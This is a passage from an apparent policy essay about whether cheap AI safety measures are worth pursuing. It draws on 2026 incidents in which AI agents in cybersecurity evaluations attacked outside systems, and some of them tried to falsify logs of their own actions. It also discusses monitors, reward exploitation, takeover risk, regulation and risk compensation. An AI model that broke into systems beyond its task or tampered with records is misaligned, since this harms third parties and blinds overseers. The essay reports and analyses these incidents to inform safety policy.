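OpenAI's other results are preliminary but consistent with this. A model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and software that customers' models use. With the same reduction, about seven of the 700 attackers would still have joined in. Seven agents could not have organised the same campaign, but one capable agent might have managed a smaller break-in.

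OpenAI could also have looked more closely at the tasks. The test had 898, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The company could not be sure which tasks were impossible, but it could have given agents an acceptable way to report that they were stuck.

Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing its own transcripts, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and that the earliest break-in dated from April. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's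 own systems would ever have caught the problem.

Some of the companies' next steps were expensive. OpenAI separated risky work from the internet and from its other systems, which, as described earlier, was very costly and caused long delays. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists stronger isolation and stricter controls on training among Anthropic's changes. Both companies evidently concluded that turning on monitoring and reading the logs would not be enough.

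The incidents weaken both sides' assumptions about who causes the danger, because they happened at two of the companies with the best reputations for safety. Waiting for the most reckless developer to fail would therefore have been a mistake. (Less open companies may have had incidents that they didn't find or disclose.) The incidents also show that a company can adopt a measure and still not use it where it is needed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case, in which classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

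If the companies with 90% of the market apply the safeguard to only half of their dangerous activity, it prevents 0.9 × 0.5 × 80% = 36% of the harm that is proportional to use, instead of the 72% calculated earlier. Extending a measure to the rest of a company's work may therefore prevent as much harm as persuading many new companies to adopt it.

### The case for asking for more

Even before these incidents, Shlegeris had become more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. In his June 2026 post for Redwood Research, he wrote that looking at safety from a company's point of view had been healthy because it discouraged impractical suggestions. But he worried that it had made him think too much about what people with little influence can do, and too little about how to bring about major changes.

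His estimates of the danger help explain the change. If the risk of takeover is 20% a year, the higher of the two figures he has mentioned, the risk over three years is 49%. Cheap measures that remove a quarter of the yearly risk would reduce that to 39%. This would be a large benefit for a low cost, but most people would want to reduce the risk further.

Michael Dickens applies similar reasoning to weak laws. He wants an international ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and he thinks weak regulation can do little by itself to prevent extinction. A system that could kill everyone might also deceive the people testing it. Rules on protecting model weights would help a great deal if they worked, but they would have to be too strict to count as weak regulation. He considers mandatory safety frameworks only a minor gain, because most frontier developers already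 publish one and a legal duty to follow it may encourage them to promise less.

Dickens still supports weak laws, mainly for what they might make possible later. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections can bring alarming behaviour to light before a catastrophe. A government that wants to restrict dangerous development will also need to know who is able to do it. Dickens is unsure whether a small law makes a bigger one more likely. Psychologists have tested whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one, and he found that a 1983 review of those experiments gave mixed results.

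The events of July support his point about disclosure. OpenAI admitted what its agents had done, Anthropic started looking two days later, and within another week Anthropic had found and disclosed three break-ins of its own. Publishing an incident report costs little compared with isolating a research system, but OpenAI's report led Anthropic to discover a problem it had missed for months. Both companies then paused some of their work. A cheap measure can therefore help create pressure for expensive ones, though only after something has gone wrong.

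Dickens mainly worries that campaigners will spend time on weak bills that they could have spent on strong ones. But publicly supporting a bill that isn't competing with a stronger one takes very little time, so an organisation can do that and still put most of its effort into stricter rules. Companies' voluntary measures also need not take effort away from stricter rules, because the engineers who can improve a monitor may not be the people who can influence an international treaty.

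A weak law can also do harm if it applies to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. Weak rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than having no rules. Stronger rules for both can leave everyone they cover better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. The state laws described earlier apply to the developers of frontier models, so they avoid the arrangement that had the worst results in the model. The model still gives legislators a reason not to regulate only the specialists.

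### Whether the benefits last

Cheap measures may work less well as models improve. The commenter on Redwood's blog who feared that better hacking would erase the gains also pointed out that companies often run models without their usual restrictions, give them targets to attack and monitor them less closely. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face under broadly these conditions.

Some of those agents studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the records they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. If that is right, its monitoring would still have worked this time, but a company can't assume it would work on a more capable model. Models' written reasoning has also become a less reliable guide to their behaviour, as OpenAI found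 with Astra.

Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the same behaviour, including a task with no permitted solution, but says that more advanced models are harder to monitor and to stop from exploiting their rewards. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

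Karnofsky replies that simple measures may not have to work forever. He expects a period in which AI systems are roughly as capable as people, and thinks fairly simple precautions might be enough to get useful work from them even if they are somewhat misaligned. With enough copies working quickly, a few months could provide thousands or even millions of person-years of research on alignment, measuring risk and enforcing agreements. That research might produce the stronger protections that more capable systems need.

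This makes cheap measures more valuable than their lifespan suggests, but only if companies use those months for safety. A company in a close race could instead use the same systems to make the next model more capable. Karnofsky put the odds of a good outcome at roughly 50% if people remain reckless, and he doesn't consider that an acceptable risk.

Safety measures can also improve as models do. Monitors are usually AI models themselves, and Anthropic's classifiers became both cheaper and harder to defeat within a year, as far as its tests could show. A developer should test old safeguards against each new model and stop relying on any that fail. The cost of this testing is part of the safety tax.

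### Whether cheaper safety encourages more risk

A company may do something more dangerous because it has a good safeguard, just as a cyclist may ride faster because she is wearing a helmet. This is called *risk compensation*. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring how risk compensation might affect competing AI developers.

In their model, a developer can build a more capable system if it accepts a higher risk of disaster. Better safety techniques reduce the risk at each level of capability. The developer can then keep its system as it is and be safer, or build a more capable one until the risk returns to its old level. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, explains that helmets and seatbelts usually keep some of their benefit even when people respond by taking more risks, but that competition between AI companies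 could cancel all the benefit of better safety techniques.

For example, a company that tolerates a 2% chance of disaster may be holding back a more capable model because it thinks that model has a 4% chance of causing one. If a new safeguard halves the risk of both this model and the current one, the company can release the more capable model at a risk of 2%. Its customers then get a better product, but everyone else is no safer.

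A company that is already building the most capable system it can has nothing more dangerous to move on to when safety techniques improve, so it can't cancel out the benefit that way. Better techniques therefore help most at companies that give safety the least attention, provided they use them. At a company that holds models back, a move to more dangerous models may cancel out a small improvement entirely, and only a large improvement is sure to reduce the risk.

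Leading companies have held models back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic judged one model too dangerous to release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic later released Fable 5, which had the same abilities, with cautious classifiers. The classifiers made the release safer, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have released the model without them. OpenAI similarly says it will resume paused work once it has better safeguards, so those safeguards would make the work safer but also allow it to go ahead.

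Modeling Cooperation thinks better safety is highly unlikely to increase the total risk in practice, because this happens in the model only under quite restrictive assumptions. Even if developers respond to better safety by taking more risks, this may cancel only part of the benefit. Many cheap measures also don't make a dangerous release easier to justify. For instance, a company that lets its staff report problems safely is more likely to hear reasons to delay.

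The risk is greatest for safeguards that a company cites to justify going ahead. People who ask for such a safeguard could also ask the company to keep its existing limits, such as the length of its tests and the capability level at which it stops. That would preserve more of the benefit, but the company would give up more by agreeing, because it would no longer get a faster release in return.
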